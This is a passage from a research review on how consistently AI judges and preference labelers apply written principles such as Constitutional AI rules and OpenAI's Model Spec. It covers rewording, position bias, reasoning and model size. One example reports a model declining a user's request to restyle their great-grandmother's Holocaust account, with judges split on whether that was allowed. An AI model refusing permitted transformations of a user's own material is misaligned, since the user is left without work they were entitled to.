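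JudgeSense has no control of this kind, but its judges weren't ignoring the question. On the preference items, 24 of the 25 judges chose the human-preferred response more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Are two wordings ever equivalent?

One could object that two phrases never mean exactly the same thing, so a judge that changes its verdict may be responding to a real difference. Some of Weng and colleagues' examples are open to this objection. Consent isn't quite the same as authorization. The original privacy clause requires authorization for sharing information but doesn't promise that authorized sharing is always fine, while the version that puts the exception first calls authorized sharing "acceptable". All three annotators still accepted rewrites of this kind.

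Weng and colleagues reply that a policy is a decision rule, that the order of its clauses implies no priority, and that a judge should apply the whole text. When they repeated part of their analysis without the moved exceptions, many of the remaining flips were on clear-cut records. But the objection somewhat weakens their main figures, because without exception placement only Gemini and Haiku still show a statistically clear excess in the main experiment, and Haiku's comes from sentence structure alone.

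The results also contain some evidence against the objection that differences in meaning caused the flips. If that were true, synonyms should cause the most flips, because replacing words changes the meaning more easily than rearranging them. In the main experiment, synonyms caused the fewest flips for all five judges.

Bellibatlu and colleagues have weaker evidence that their paired instructions mean the same thing. An automatic check confirmed that both instructions in each pair ask for the same set of answers, in the same direction and about the same quality. It can't confirm that they ask for the same judgment, and the researchers acknowledge that no independent person or model rated the pairs. They discarded an earlier check by language models because its validators had drawn on the same code that generated the pairs. Their main defence is that readers can inspect the pairs themselves,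 since all 880 items rely on 40 pairs of short instructions, which the paper prints in full. In most pairs, the two instructions are hard to tell apart in meaning.

Both teams also avoid requiring exact equivalence. Any two prompts will produce slightly different probabilities, so Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a test for an effect of exactly zero only shows whether the sample was large enough. They asked instead whether the effect exceeds two points, and Weng and colleagues used a threshold of five. By that standard, the only effects large enough to matter are Gemini's average over the three rewrites and the effect of exception placement on Haiku and DeepSeek.

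The objection is much harder to answer for a vague principle. Annotators can check whether two versions of the privacy clause allow the same exceptions, but it is less clear what they would check for "shows more caution" and "is more careful". Neither phrase determines whether the checklist or the mechanic is the better answer to the road-trip question, so annotators could agree at most that both phrases leave the same questions open. A labeler that chose the checklist under one phrase and the mechanic under the other would then have made no identifiable mistake.

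Wording affects people's choices too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, include a framing test among their consistency tests for human annotators. They cite the classic finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. They accept that a preference that varies with context can still be useful for training, since choosing one response in 75% of contexts is a measurable weak preference. But they don't want a model to learn variation that follows surface wording. A pipeline that uses only one phrasing can't distinguish the two, because it never collects verdicts under another.

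### The missing experiment

Neither JudgeSense nor Weng and colleagues reworded a vague principle and asked a labeler to apply both versions to pairs of responses. No published study appears to have done this with a repeat baseline, though several come close.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 one-line principles, many from Anthropic's constitutions, and had Llama-3-8B choose between two responses under each one, for 1,800 conversations. AI preference labelers do the same task, although the researchers compared the choices with human ones outside any training run. Principles phrased positively, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", matched human choices more often than negatively phrased ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. That would raise a match rate of 55% to about 61%.

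However, the study compared different principles that the researchers had sorted into positive and negative. The positive ones may cover topics on which the labeler and people agree more easily. The study also measured agreement with people, so it can't show how many verdicts would flip if someone rewrote "most reliable" as "least unreliable". The researchers used a language model to convert every principle into a standard form beginning "Choose the response that", and they could have tested the effect of rewording by comparing labels before and after the conversion, but they didn't.

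*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) comes closest to the format of the pipeline that Bai and colleagues used. Five judges compared pairs of responses, answering with a single letter and supplying its probability. Each judge applied three versions of the criterion, with the responses in both orders. But the versions differ in meaning, because one calls for the better response and another rejects any response with a significant error. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies five similarly worded versions of a scoring guide to the same answer, but its judges score single answers instead of choosing between responses. It tests whether a model can predict, from the text of one version, whether that version's score will match at least three of the five.

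Clifford and colleagues reworded some of their automatically generated principles to make them clearer and more widely applicable, so a changed verdict could be an improvement. Their study does show that verdicts can change when the wording stays the same. They applied the same list of up to 30 principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked a response. In the other, a model applied each principle separately and the majority vote decided. The two methods chose the same response only 73.4% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise, which the researchers didn't measure for this comparison, but a developer who switched methods could change many labels without editing a principle.

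Vague principles are probably more sensitive to wording than the rules in these experiments. Suppose a rewording adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of one response, as position did in the earlier model. If that amount is 0.42, a labeler at temperature zero changes its verdict only if it previously gave that response a probability between about 40% and 50%. JudgeSense's preference items have clear human majorities, so they probably include few such pairs. A principle about long-run risk to humanity, applied to ordinary answers, would probably produce many more. Soft labels would change on every pair, with the largest shifts, about ten points, where the labeler was undecided.

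Weng and colleagues' result on exceptions may also apply to some one-line principles. One of the 16 principles that Bai and colleagues used asks for the less harmful response but adds a condition about not being preachy. A labeler might give that condition more weight if it came first. A developer could test this by labeling a few hundred pairs several times with each version of the principle, showing the responses in both orders.

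## Which written principles are applied least consistently

The experiments described so far either averaged over many principles or tested a single policy, so they can't show which principles labelers apply least consistently. He et al. ranked the principles in a whole constitution. They adapted 56 rules from the list Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and had five openly available models apply each rule to the same chatbot conversations.

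These models acted as judges. Each one read a rule, a user's message and a single response, then answered yes or no to whether the response complied. Anthropic's original principles tell a preference labeler to choose between two responses, so the researchers rephrased them. For example, "choose the response that most supports and encourages freedom" became "your response must support and encourage freedom". The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT.

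Each of the five models (Llama 3.3 70B, two generations of Qwen and two of Gemma) answered each question once, using greedy decoding. The ranking therefore measures how much the models disagree with each other, but not how often one model would contradict itself.

For each conversation, He and colleagues calculated the entropy of the five verdicts. The entropy is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 bits if they split 4–1 and 0.97 bits if they split 3–2. They then averaged the entropy over 1,000 conversations.

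### The most and least contested rules

| Your response must... | Average entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| clearly recognize a right to universal equality and fair treatment | 0.81 |
| indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.75 |
| demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control | 0.64 |
| minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 |
| demonstrate caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 |
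| demonstrate humility and minimize unnecessary capabilities or powers | 0.54 |
| resemble what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say | 0.51 |
| accurately represent yourself as an AI system | 0.50 |
| minimize insistence on discrete self-identity | 0.46 |
| prioritize obedience and minimize selfishness | 0.45 |

For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models failed to reach a unanimous answer on more than half of the conversations. They split on 94% of conversations for the equality rule and 86% for the rule about humanity's benefit. Five coin tosses would also fail to match 94% of the time, so the models were unanimous on the equality rule about as often as chance would produce. They weren't necessarily guessing, though, since three models that always answered yes and two that always answered no would disagree on every conversation.

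He and colleagues found the most agreement on the rules about respecting freedom of thought and opposing torture and slavery. Even so, at least one model disagreed with the others in 21% of ordinary conversations for the first rule and 24% for the second.

### What the contested rules have in common

Many of the contested rules concern the AI's own motives, identity or attitude to human control. By a rough count, 15 of the 56 rules do. Ten of those 15 are among the 19 most contested rules that He and colleagues list, compared with nine of the other 41. A response rarely contains evidence about these things. For example, a good pasta recipe doesn't show whether the AI that wrote it wants only what benefits humanity.

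Several of the most contested rules require a response to "recognize", "indicate" or "demonstrate" something. A recipe, for example, doesn't recognize a right to universal equality, so a judge that reads the rule literally should answer no when asked whether the recipe follows it. A judge that considers the rule irrelevant to cooking will probably answer yes. He et al. point out that Constitutional AI never checks whether a rule applies to a conversation, and their own yes/no format doesn't either. This may explain much of the disagreement over the equality rule, but they didn't test that explanation by adding a "not applicable" option.

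The rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture also imposes a positive duty but isn't contested, so a positive duty alone doesn't make a rule contested. The models may have treated silence about torture as compliance, but looked for something explicit in the response under the equality rule because it includes the word "clearly."

Of the rules about broad values, the one about a wise and friendly person ranks seventh, but one about being "ethical and moral" isn't among the 19.

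More surprisingly, the 19 don't include "Minimize long-term risks for humanity", which is very vague, or the rules about existential risks and overall threats to humanity. These rules do appear near the top of a second ranking, which He and colleagues made by running a single judge, Qwen2.5 32B, under twelve reading strategies adapted from the principles that courts use to interpret statutes. For example, a "narrow" strategy told the judge to follow the plain words, a "broad" one told it to serve the rule's purpose, and one called "omitted case" told it to treat anything the text doesn't cover as outside the rule.

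| Rule | Five models, no reading strategy | One model, twelve reading strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize universal equality | No consensus on 94% of conversations | Entropy of 0.03 at its highest, the lowest of all 56 rules |
| Oppose torture and slavery | No consensus on 24% | Average entropy 0.30, third highest |
| Respect freedom of thought | No consensus on 21% | Average entropy 0.29, fourth highest |
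| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Not among the 19 most contested | Average entropy 0.36, the highest |

The ranking of rules by disagreement between models partly reverses the ranking by sensitivity to reading instructions. The five models disagreed most about the equality rule, yet Qwen2.5 gave almost the same verdicts on it however the researchers told it to read the rule. Each model probably had its own settled view of what the rule required. The existential-risk rule shows the opposite pattern. On conversations where the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, the models' default verdicts overwhelmingly matched the broad one. The models could therefore agree with one another while their shared answer depended on a reading that the rule doesn't specify.

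The second ranking is closer to how a training pipeline works, since a pipeline normally uses one labeler. But telling a judge to read like a strict textualist is a much larger change than resampling a verdict or replacing a word with a synonym.

### Telling the judge how to read a rule

He and colleagues also tested whether giving all five models the same reading strategy would make their verdicts agree more, using the five most contested rules and 5,000 conversations. For the rule about human control, a strategy that treats any list in a rule as complete cut the average entropy from 0.64 to 0.43, but the "omitted case" strategy raised it slightly, to 0.67. For the equality rule, the best strategy cut it from 0.81 to 0.55, while the narrow strategy cut it only to 0.79.

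No strategy worked best for every rule, so a developer would have to test them rule by rule. Even with the best one, the models disagreed over equality about as much as they had over caution without a strategy. A shared strategy gives consistent verdicts only if it is the one the rule's writers would have chosen, and these experiments don't test that.

### Rewriting the rules

The researchers then chose the five rules with the highest average entropy for Qwen2.5 32B under the twelve strategies, and had a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, rewrite them so that every strategy would lead to the same verdict.

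They compared two methods. In the first, the smaller model was given three conversations that had caused disagreement and proposed ten revisions per round, and they kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the second, they trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, basing 80% of the reward on agreement across the twelve strategies and 20% on closeness to the original wording. The table shows how the best rewrites, which came from the second method, performed on 5,000 new conversations.

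| Original: your response must... | Entropy before | Rewrite: your response must... | Entropy after | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.027 | 0.43 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation, family and property rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon anyone's privacy, reputation, family or property rights | 0.096 | 0.71 |
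| respect the right to freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain any content that violates that right | 0.051 | 0.67 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.016 | 1.00 |

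These are large improvements. Any split among twelve verdicts has an entropy of at least 0.41 bits, so an average of 0.033 bits means that all twelve strategies led to the same verdict on at least 92% of conversations. The starting values are less certain, because the rule about overall threats had an average entropy of 0.29 bits in the ranking but 0.41 bits on the test conversations, a gap too large to be sampling error.

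The last column comes from a human check in which up to seven annotators scored each rewrite 1 if it mostly kept the original meaning, −1 if it changed it significantly and 0 if they were unsure. A majority approved each of the five. The torture rule had the lowest average, 0.43. Its rewrite turns a duty to oppose something into a ban on promoting it. (The paper's discussion describes the reverse change, but its lists of rules agree on the direction given here.) A neutral account of how medieval torture worked would arguably break the original rule but comply with the new one.

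The prompting method did much worse on this check, and only its rewrite of the privacy rule got majority approval. The method turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a rule that every response must include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Six of the seven annotators judged that this changed the meaning, and the seventh was unsure.

The training reward and the final test used the same judge and the same twelve strategies, so the experiment shows that a rule can be fitted to one model's readings, but not that other models would agree on how to read the new wording. Some evidence suggests they might not. When Clifford and colleagues rewrote principles and applied them to response pairs, two different models agreed hardly more often than before on which response a principle favoured, and slightly less often on whether it applied (80.9%, down from 82.8%). But their procedure aimed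 for principles that predict human choices and apply widely, and didn't directly reward agreement.

### When nearly every response passes

A rewrite can lower entropy without making a principle more useful, as the rhyme rule shows. Hardly any chatbot response contains a safety rhyme, so the answer is no under every interpretation of the rule. A ban on promoting torture could have a similar problem, because almost every response complies with it and the answer would almost always be yes.

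He et al. report how often verdicts matched but not how many responses passed, so the following is reasoning, not a measured result. Suppose a labeler has to choose between the checklist and the mechanic in the road-trip example under the rule against promoting torture. Both responses comply, so, as with the address principle, something other than the rule must decide the label. A judge that checked each response separately would answer yes both times and so be perfectly consistent. The rewrite may also remove useful information from pairs where torture comes up. Under the original wording, a response that condemns torture beats one that merely describes it, but under the new wording they tie.

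Other studies suggest that such ties are common. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated scenarios that force a trade-off between two values, had five OpenAI models respond to each one, and checked the responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. In a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, all five responses complied in 76% of them, according to a majority of three judges. In those cases, a labeler asked only which responses complied could not have ranked them.

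In one example, a user in a dangerous situation asks how to build a weapon for self-defense. All five models refuse to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggest legal ways to stay safe and others just refuse. The judge rates every response as compliant, although a user would presumably find some much more helpful than others.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term indifference for cases where no principle in a list favours either of two responses, which leaves the annotator free to choose for any reason or none. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses from two safety datasets under 21 short principles, outside any training run, and allowed it to answer that neither response was better. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, either at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, or none of the 21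 favoured either response. The researchers warn that making principles more specific may reduce conflict only by increasing indifference. With the option to choose neither, GPT-4o showed position bias on only 0.7% of cases in one dataset and 3% in the other, which fits the idea that forced choices between equally compliant responses cause part of the bias.

### Positive and negative wording

Kyrychenko and colleagues' comparison of 185 one-line principles is a rough check on this reasoning, because their model had to choose between two responses, as a labeler does. Its choices matched human ones 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Narrow prohibitions scored lowest: 51.1% for not building a relationship with the user, and 51.3% each for not giving financial advice and for caution about medical advice. The rule against medical advice was also one of the five most consistent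 rules in He and colleagues' single-model test. So a rule can look very consistent on single responses and still contribute almost nothing when the labeler has to choose between two.

A match rate near 50% could come from random labels, or from a model correctly applying the medical principle to pairs that people judged on other grounds. But most chatbot conversations don't involve medical advice, so the principle may favor neither response in most pairs, which would also produce a rate near 50%.

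Three of the five best rewrites by He and colleagues improved consistency by turning a duty into a prohibition. But in the comparison by Kyrychenko and colleagues, positively worded principles matched human choices better. Wording that reduces disagreement may therefore make a principle less useful for picking the better response.

Principles about behaviour, such as "choose the response that avoids giving advice", matched human choices slightly more often than principles about lasting traits, such as reliability. The odds ratio was 0.95 for traits relative to behaviours. This difference is little more than one percentage point, too small to guide how a principle is drafted.

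The pattern reversed after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 11,230 conversations from a harmlessness dataset, using labels made under Anthropic's principles. A separate copy of Llama-3-8B then compared the trained and untrained models' responses under each principle. The trained model won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on caution about medical advice, but only 29% on recognizing universal equality and 26% on being friendly.

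The researchers suggest that models follow clear, specific prohibitions more easily than abstract positive goals. Alternatively, harmlessness training may have made the model more guarded, which would raise its score on prohibitions and lower its score on friendliness. The researchers didn't measure how consistent the labels were, so the result can't show that inconsistent labels caused the weak scores.

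### Specific and general principles

Developers have argued about how specific the principles should be since soon after Constitutional AI appeared. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues compared a few general principles about what is good for humanity with more specific ones. According to the summary by Kyrychenko and colleagues, the general principles produced fairly harmless assistants, but specific principles gave finer control over behaviour. The comparison concerned the assistants' behaviour, not how consistently the labeler applied either kind of principle.

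*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested how much a more detailed definition helps models agree on whether a conversation contains harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. Six models classified WildChat conversations, once under a one-paragraph definition and once under a long document with decision rules, exclusions and worked examples (more than 300 lines for harassment). The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which a second model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether anyone intended harm.

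| Second model | Harassment: paragraph | Harassment: long document | Hate speech: paragraph | Hate speech: long document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

Berlin and Swanda highlight the drop from 22.9 to 0.4, a 57-fold reduction. Detail helped much less on hate speech, where the paragraph was already enough to settle most cases. Some of the gain on harassment may have come from narrowing the category, because the long document excludes fiction without a real target and hostility directed at the AI. As few as 16 of the sampled conversations counted as harassment under it. With so few positives, only a chance-corrected measure could show how much of the improvement remains. However, targeted edits also made the document more accurate, raising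 its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.47 to 0.65.

AI judges can disagree even when given a long document. Zhang and colleagues gave the entire Model Spec to three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and had them classify 5,000 responses as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Pair of judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
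| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Fleiss' kappa among Claude, o3 and Gemini was 0.42, well short of reliable agreement. They disagreed partly because Claude was stricter, flagging 48.1% of responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, against 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Strictness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the figures imply that about 22.5% of responses were flagged by Claude but not by o3, and about 10% by o3 but not by Claude.

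Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the Model Spec, not from carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied a detailed outline that omitted both. The o3 judge found no false statements and accepted the response. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories conflicts with the Model Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. The Model Spec doesn't specify whether an omission can violate that requirement.

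In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets an assistant push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude disapproved, citing a passage that lets users transform their own material. Both passages were relevant, so defining either one more precisely wouldn't have resolved the case. The document would also need to specify which passage takes priority.

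The results therefore probably differ from Berlin and Swanda's more because of the task than because of length. Berlin and Swanda's judges applied one definition at a time to mostly harmless conversations, while Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios to bring values into conflict and had their judges apply every principle at once.

### From yes/no verdicts to one labeler's choices

Most of this evidence concerns disagreement between models, or between prompts, about whether a single response complies with a rule. A preference labeler is usually one model choosing between two responses, so its consistency could be quite different. No study here sampled one labeler repeatedly on the same pairs and reported the results for each principle.

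Berlin and Swanda classified each conversation once per model and argue that variation between runs can't exceed variation between models. This holds for the rate of disagreement between runs averaged over the two models, by the same arithmetic as for a changed prompt, but the noisier model's own rate can be higher. If the models answer yes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, their answers differ from each other 42% of the time, while two runs of the first model differ 48% of the time.

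The limit also does not hold under greedy decoding, which He and colleagues used for their five-model ranking. The invented figures below illustrate how much the two kinds of consistency can differ.

| Probability that each of five models answers yes | Greedy verdicts | Entropy across models | Run-to-run disagreement of one model when sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 3 yes, 2 no | 0.97 | 2% |
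| 0.55 for all five | 5 yes | 0 | 49.5% |

The first row may resemble the equality rule, on which labels differed between models but Qwen2.5's were steady. A developer using one labeler would get repeatable labels under that rule, but switching to another model could reverse many of them. In the second row, five models appear to agree on a rule under which each has almost no preference.

Which rules are hard to apply consistently also depends on whether judges assess one response or choose between two. Judges may disagree about whether the car checklist is cautious enough to comply with the caution rule but agree that sending the user to a mechanic is more cautious, in which case their different thresholds would not affect the label. Yes/no tests probably overstate the inconsistency of rules like this one, which responses can follow to different degrees, and understate it for narrow prohibitions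 that both responses usually satisfy.

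## Comparisons across model size and amount of reasoning

A developer whose labeler contradicts itself could switch to a larger model or let the model reason in writing before it answers. Earlier results on size are mixed. The order of the responses influenced the smallest PaLM 2 model far more than the two larger ones, but Ayyagari found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more consistent across reruns than the larger Claude Sonnet models. Reasoning can also help or hurt, depending on how the labeler uses it. Nearly all the experiments below tested judges, and only the one by Bai and colleagues involved a labeler in a training pipeline.

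### How reasoning changes a label

A vague principle leaves the labeler to decide what the words mean for a particular pair. In the road-trip case, a labeler that reasons first might take "more caution" to mean the lowest chance of a breakdown, which favours the mechanic, or checking the most hazards, which favours the checklist. If its reasoning nearly always leads to the same interpretation, the labeler will rarely contradict itself. Otherwise, the label depends on which chain of reasoning the model happened to write.

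The figures below are invented. All three labelers store soft labels.

| Labeler | Soft label for the checklist | Average label | Chance that two calls favour different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.7 on every call | 0.70 | 0% |
| Reasons first, chains split 70–30 | 0.98 or 0.02 | 0.69 | 42% |
| Reasons first, chains split 95–5 | 0.98 or 0.02 | 0.93 | 10% |

Let *p*ᵣ be the probability of response 1 after a particular chain of reasoning, and *p̄* its average over all chains. The variance of a sampled hard label is then

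*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ᵣ(1 − *p*ᵣ) + variance of *p*ᵣ.

A soft label records the doubt that remains after the reasoning, measured by the average of *p*ᵣ(1 − *p*ᵣ). A soft label from a single call misses the disagreement between chains, which is the variance of *p*ᵣ. When every chain ends nearly certain, almost all the variance in the labels comes from this disagreement, so one soft label is about as noisy as a hard one. Greedy decoding hides this disagreement by repeating a single chain.

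When Bai and colleagues had a labeler write out its reasoning after the words "Let's think step-by-step", the reasoning usually named the better response outright. The probabilities that followed were therefore close to 0 or 1, which the researchers considered badly calibrated, and assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly and limiting them to 40–60% helped more, so the researchers used the narrower range. They describe these improvements qualitatively.

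The 40–60% limit changes a label of 0.98 to 0.6, which pulls the reward model's scores towards a gap of 0.41 instead of 3.9. But nearly every label is then 0.4 or 0.6, so a close pair gets the same label as an obvious one. A chain of reasoning that reached the minority reading still pulls the scores in the wrong direction, though less strongly. Bai and colleagues noted that real soft labels would require several chains of reasoning per pair.

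Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the same narrowing in judges. When GPT-4o chose between two chatbot responses from MT-Bench, the standard deviation of its verdict was 0.114 if it answered immediately and 0.012 if it explained itself first. (An even split would give 0.5.) For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviations were 0.331 and 0.186. The judges used greedy decoding for their explanations, so these figures show how uncertain a judge was after one explanation, but not how often a different explanation would have led it to the opposite verdict.

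Smaller models chose correctly more often when they explained first. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without one, when the researchers used its probabilities and averaged over both orders of the responses. GPT-4o scored 88.6% with an explanation and 90.5% without one, though it did slightly better with an explanation on MT-Bench. A developer with a strong labeler may therefore lose little accuracy by reading its probabilities directly, without asking for an explanation first.

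### Asking the same question again

The best evidence on size comes from JudgeSense, in which Bellibatlu and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3 at temperature zero. On all four tasks, larger models gave more consistent answers to identical prompts.

| Judge | Choosing the better chatbot response | Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 82.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 91.2% | 78.0% |
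| Qwen3 32B | 99.6% | 97.6% |

Unreadable answers explain part of the gap in the middle column. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted them as disagreements, and 11% of the 8B model's answers were unreadable, compared with none of the 32B model's. Unreadable answers were rare in the coherence ratings, where the gap was even larger.

Model size is a poor predictor of consistency across model families. Llama 3.1 8B repeated all its coherence ratings, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2 repeated only 67% of theirs. Norman and colleagues report that earlier DeepSeek and GLM models write a built-in reasoning trace before answering. Such a trace can amplify rounding differences, but Bellibatlu and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, so the instability may have another cause.

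Experiments that change how much a single judge reasons mostly measure accuracy. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grades on 84.0% of 200 proofs, both at its default setting (about 2,400 reasoning tokens) and at its high setting (about 10,400). Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. Without repeats at the same setting, we can't tell whether extra reasoning or chance caused them. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, improved from 72% at its lowest setting to 84% at its highest. However, a proof is either valid or not, and we found no experiment that varies a judge's reasoning effort under a vague principle.

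A larger model from the same family will therefore probably repeat its own labels more often, although only the Qwen3 comparison supports this directly. Reasoning adds variation to soft labels that is absent when the probabilities are read directly. For sampled hard labels, reasoning could increase or reduce disagreement, depending on whether the chains reach the same label.

### Swapping the two responses

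In their main experiment (SAGE), Feng, Wang and colleagues asked 13 judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. They then repeated the experiment but asked only for the verdict. The table shows how often swapping the order changed the verdict.

| Judge | Easy set: explanation first | Easy set: verdict only | Hard set: explanation first | Hard set: verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
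| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.7% | 16.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |

Removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent on the easy set, but only 7 on the hard set. Feng, Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation on hard pairs, while top models don't. Their examples don't fit this well. When both gave explanations, Qwen3 30B, which they call weaker, was more consistent than DeepSeek V3, which they call top-tier. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, improved by 8.5 points without an explanation. The comparison also may not have removed all reasoning, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 can reason internally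 before a short answer.

Random variation between runs probably explains little of the hard-set rates. In a separate check, the researchers had a judge repeat 800 comparisons 20 times each and concluded that a single verdict matches the most common one at least 97% of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree on at most about 6% of pairs.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 4B with its built-in reasoning on and off, using the same prompt. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, its consistency when the two responses were swapped was 83.4% without reasoning and 91.3% with it. The gain was 20 points on reasoning problems, 7 on difficult chat questions, 4 on safety and zero on ordinary chat. The study didn't measure disagreement between identical runs and used a slightly lower temperature with reasoning on, so part of the gain may come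 from reduced noise.

The largest gain came on problems where a judge can work out the right answer, which a vague principle rarely allows. On safety, which is closer to the principles in AI feedback, written criteria improved accuracy more than reasoning did. Qwen3 4B scored 84.2% with neither reasoning nor a rubric, 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with a detailed safety rubric. The 1.7B model showed the same pattern, but the rubric made the 0.6B model less accurate.

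More reasoning had modest or mixed effects on judges' consistency in SAGE. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning from low to high made it more consistent, but Feng, Wang and colleagues call the improvement minor. They also tested two JudgeLRM models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason about comparisons. On the hard set, the 7B model changed 64.3% of its verdicts after a swap, compared with 81.5% for its base model, but the 3B model changed 75.7%, compared with 68.7% for its base model.

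Size seems to matter more, if we measure it by the parameters a model uses for each token. On the hard set, Qwen3 4B changed 38.8% of its verdicts, Qwen3 30B changed 41.3% and Qwen3 235B changed 33.1%, so the swap rate doesn't fall steadily with total size. But the two larger models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only 3.3 billion and 22 billion parameters for each token. When the models are ranked by parameters in use, the swap rate falls steadily with size on both the easy and the hard set. Three models are weak evidence, but Norman and colleagues' results are consistent with this pattern. They found almost no net position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a strong one in the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash.

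A stronger model should therefore reduce order effects somewhat, but reasoning is unlikely to remove them on the close pairs that preference labeling produces.

### Transitivity

A labeler's choices are transitive if they fit a single ranking. If the labeler prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. This matters for training because a reward model gives each response one score, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

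Feng, Wang and colleagues tested transitivity with the six answers to each question. Judging every pair in both orders gives 30 verdicts. Their score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed:

min over rankings *o* of Σ 1[*y*ᵢⱼ ≠ *o*ᵢⱼ], summed over all *i* ≠ *j*,

where *y*ᵢⱼ is the judge's verdict when answer *i* comes first and *o*ᵢⱼ is the verdict that the ranking implies. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 4.1 changes per question and Llama 3.1 8B needed 8.9.

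Most of this score comes from the swap rate. If a judge's two verdicts on a pair contradict each other, at least one has to change, so with 15 pairs the score is at least 15 times the swap rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that minimum is 3.75 of the 4.1 changes. Across the 13 judges, the score on the hard set exceeds the minimum by an average of about 0.4 changes with an explanation and 0.35 without one. Written reasoning therefore made almost no difference to transitivity beyond its effect on the swap rate.

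The small remainder doesn't show that the judges follow a coherent ranking. When a judge gives contradictory verdicts on a pair, a ranking can usually place the two items in either order and fit the verdicts equally well. A judge that often reverses itself therefore has few consistent preferences left that could form a cycle.

### Rewording

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that parameter count didn't predict stability under rewording within the Qwen3 family. The table shows the points lost after subtracting each judge's own noise.

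| Judge | Same choice under two wordings | Points lost, choice | Same coherence rating under two wordings | Points lost, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 76.9% | 6.5 | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.9% | 5.0 | 57.6% | 20.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.4% | 2.7 | 70.4% | 27.2 |

As models get larger, the loss shrinks for choices between two responses but grows for coherence ratings. The losses were 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points for judgments of whether a statement is correct, and 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points for relevance.

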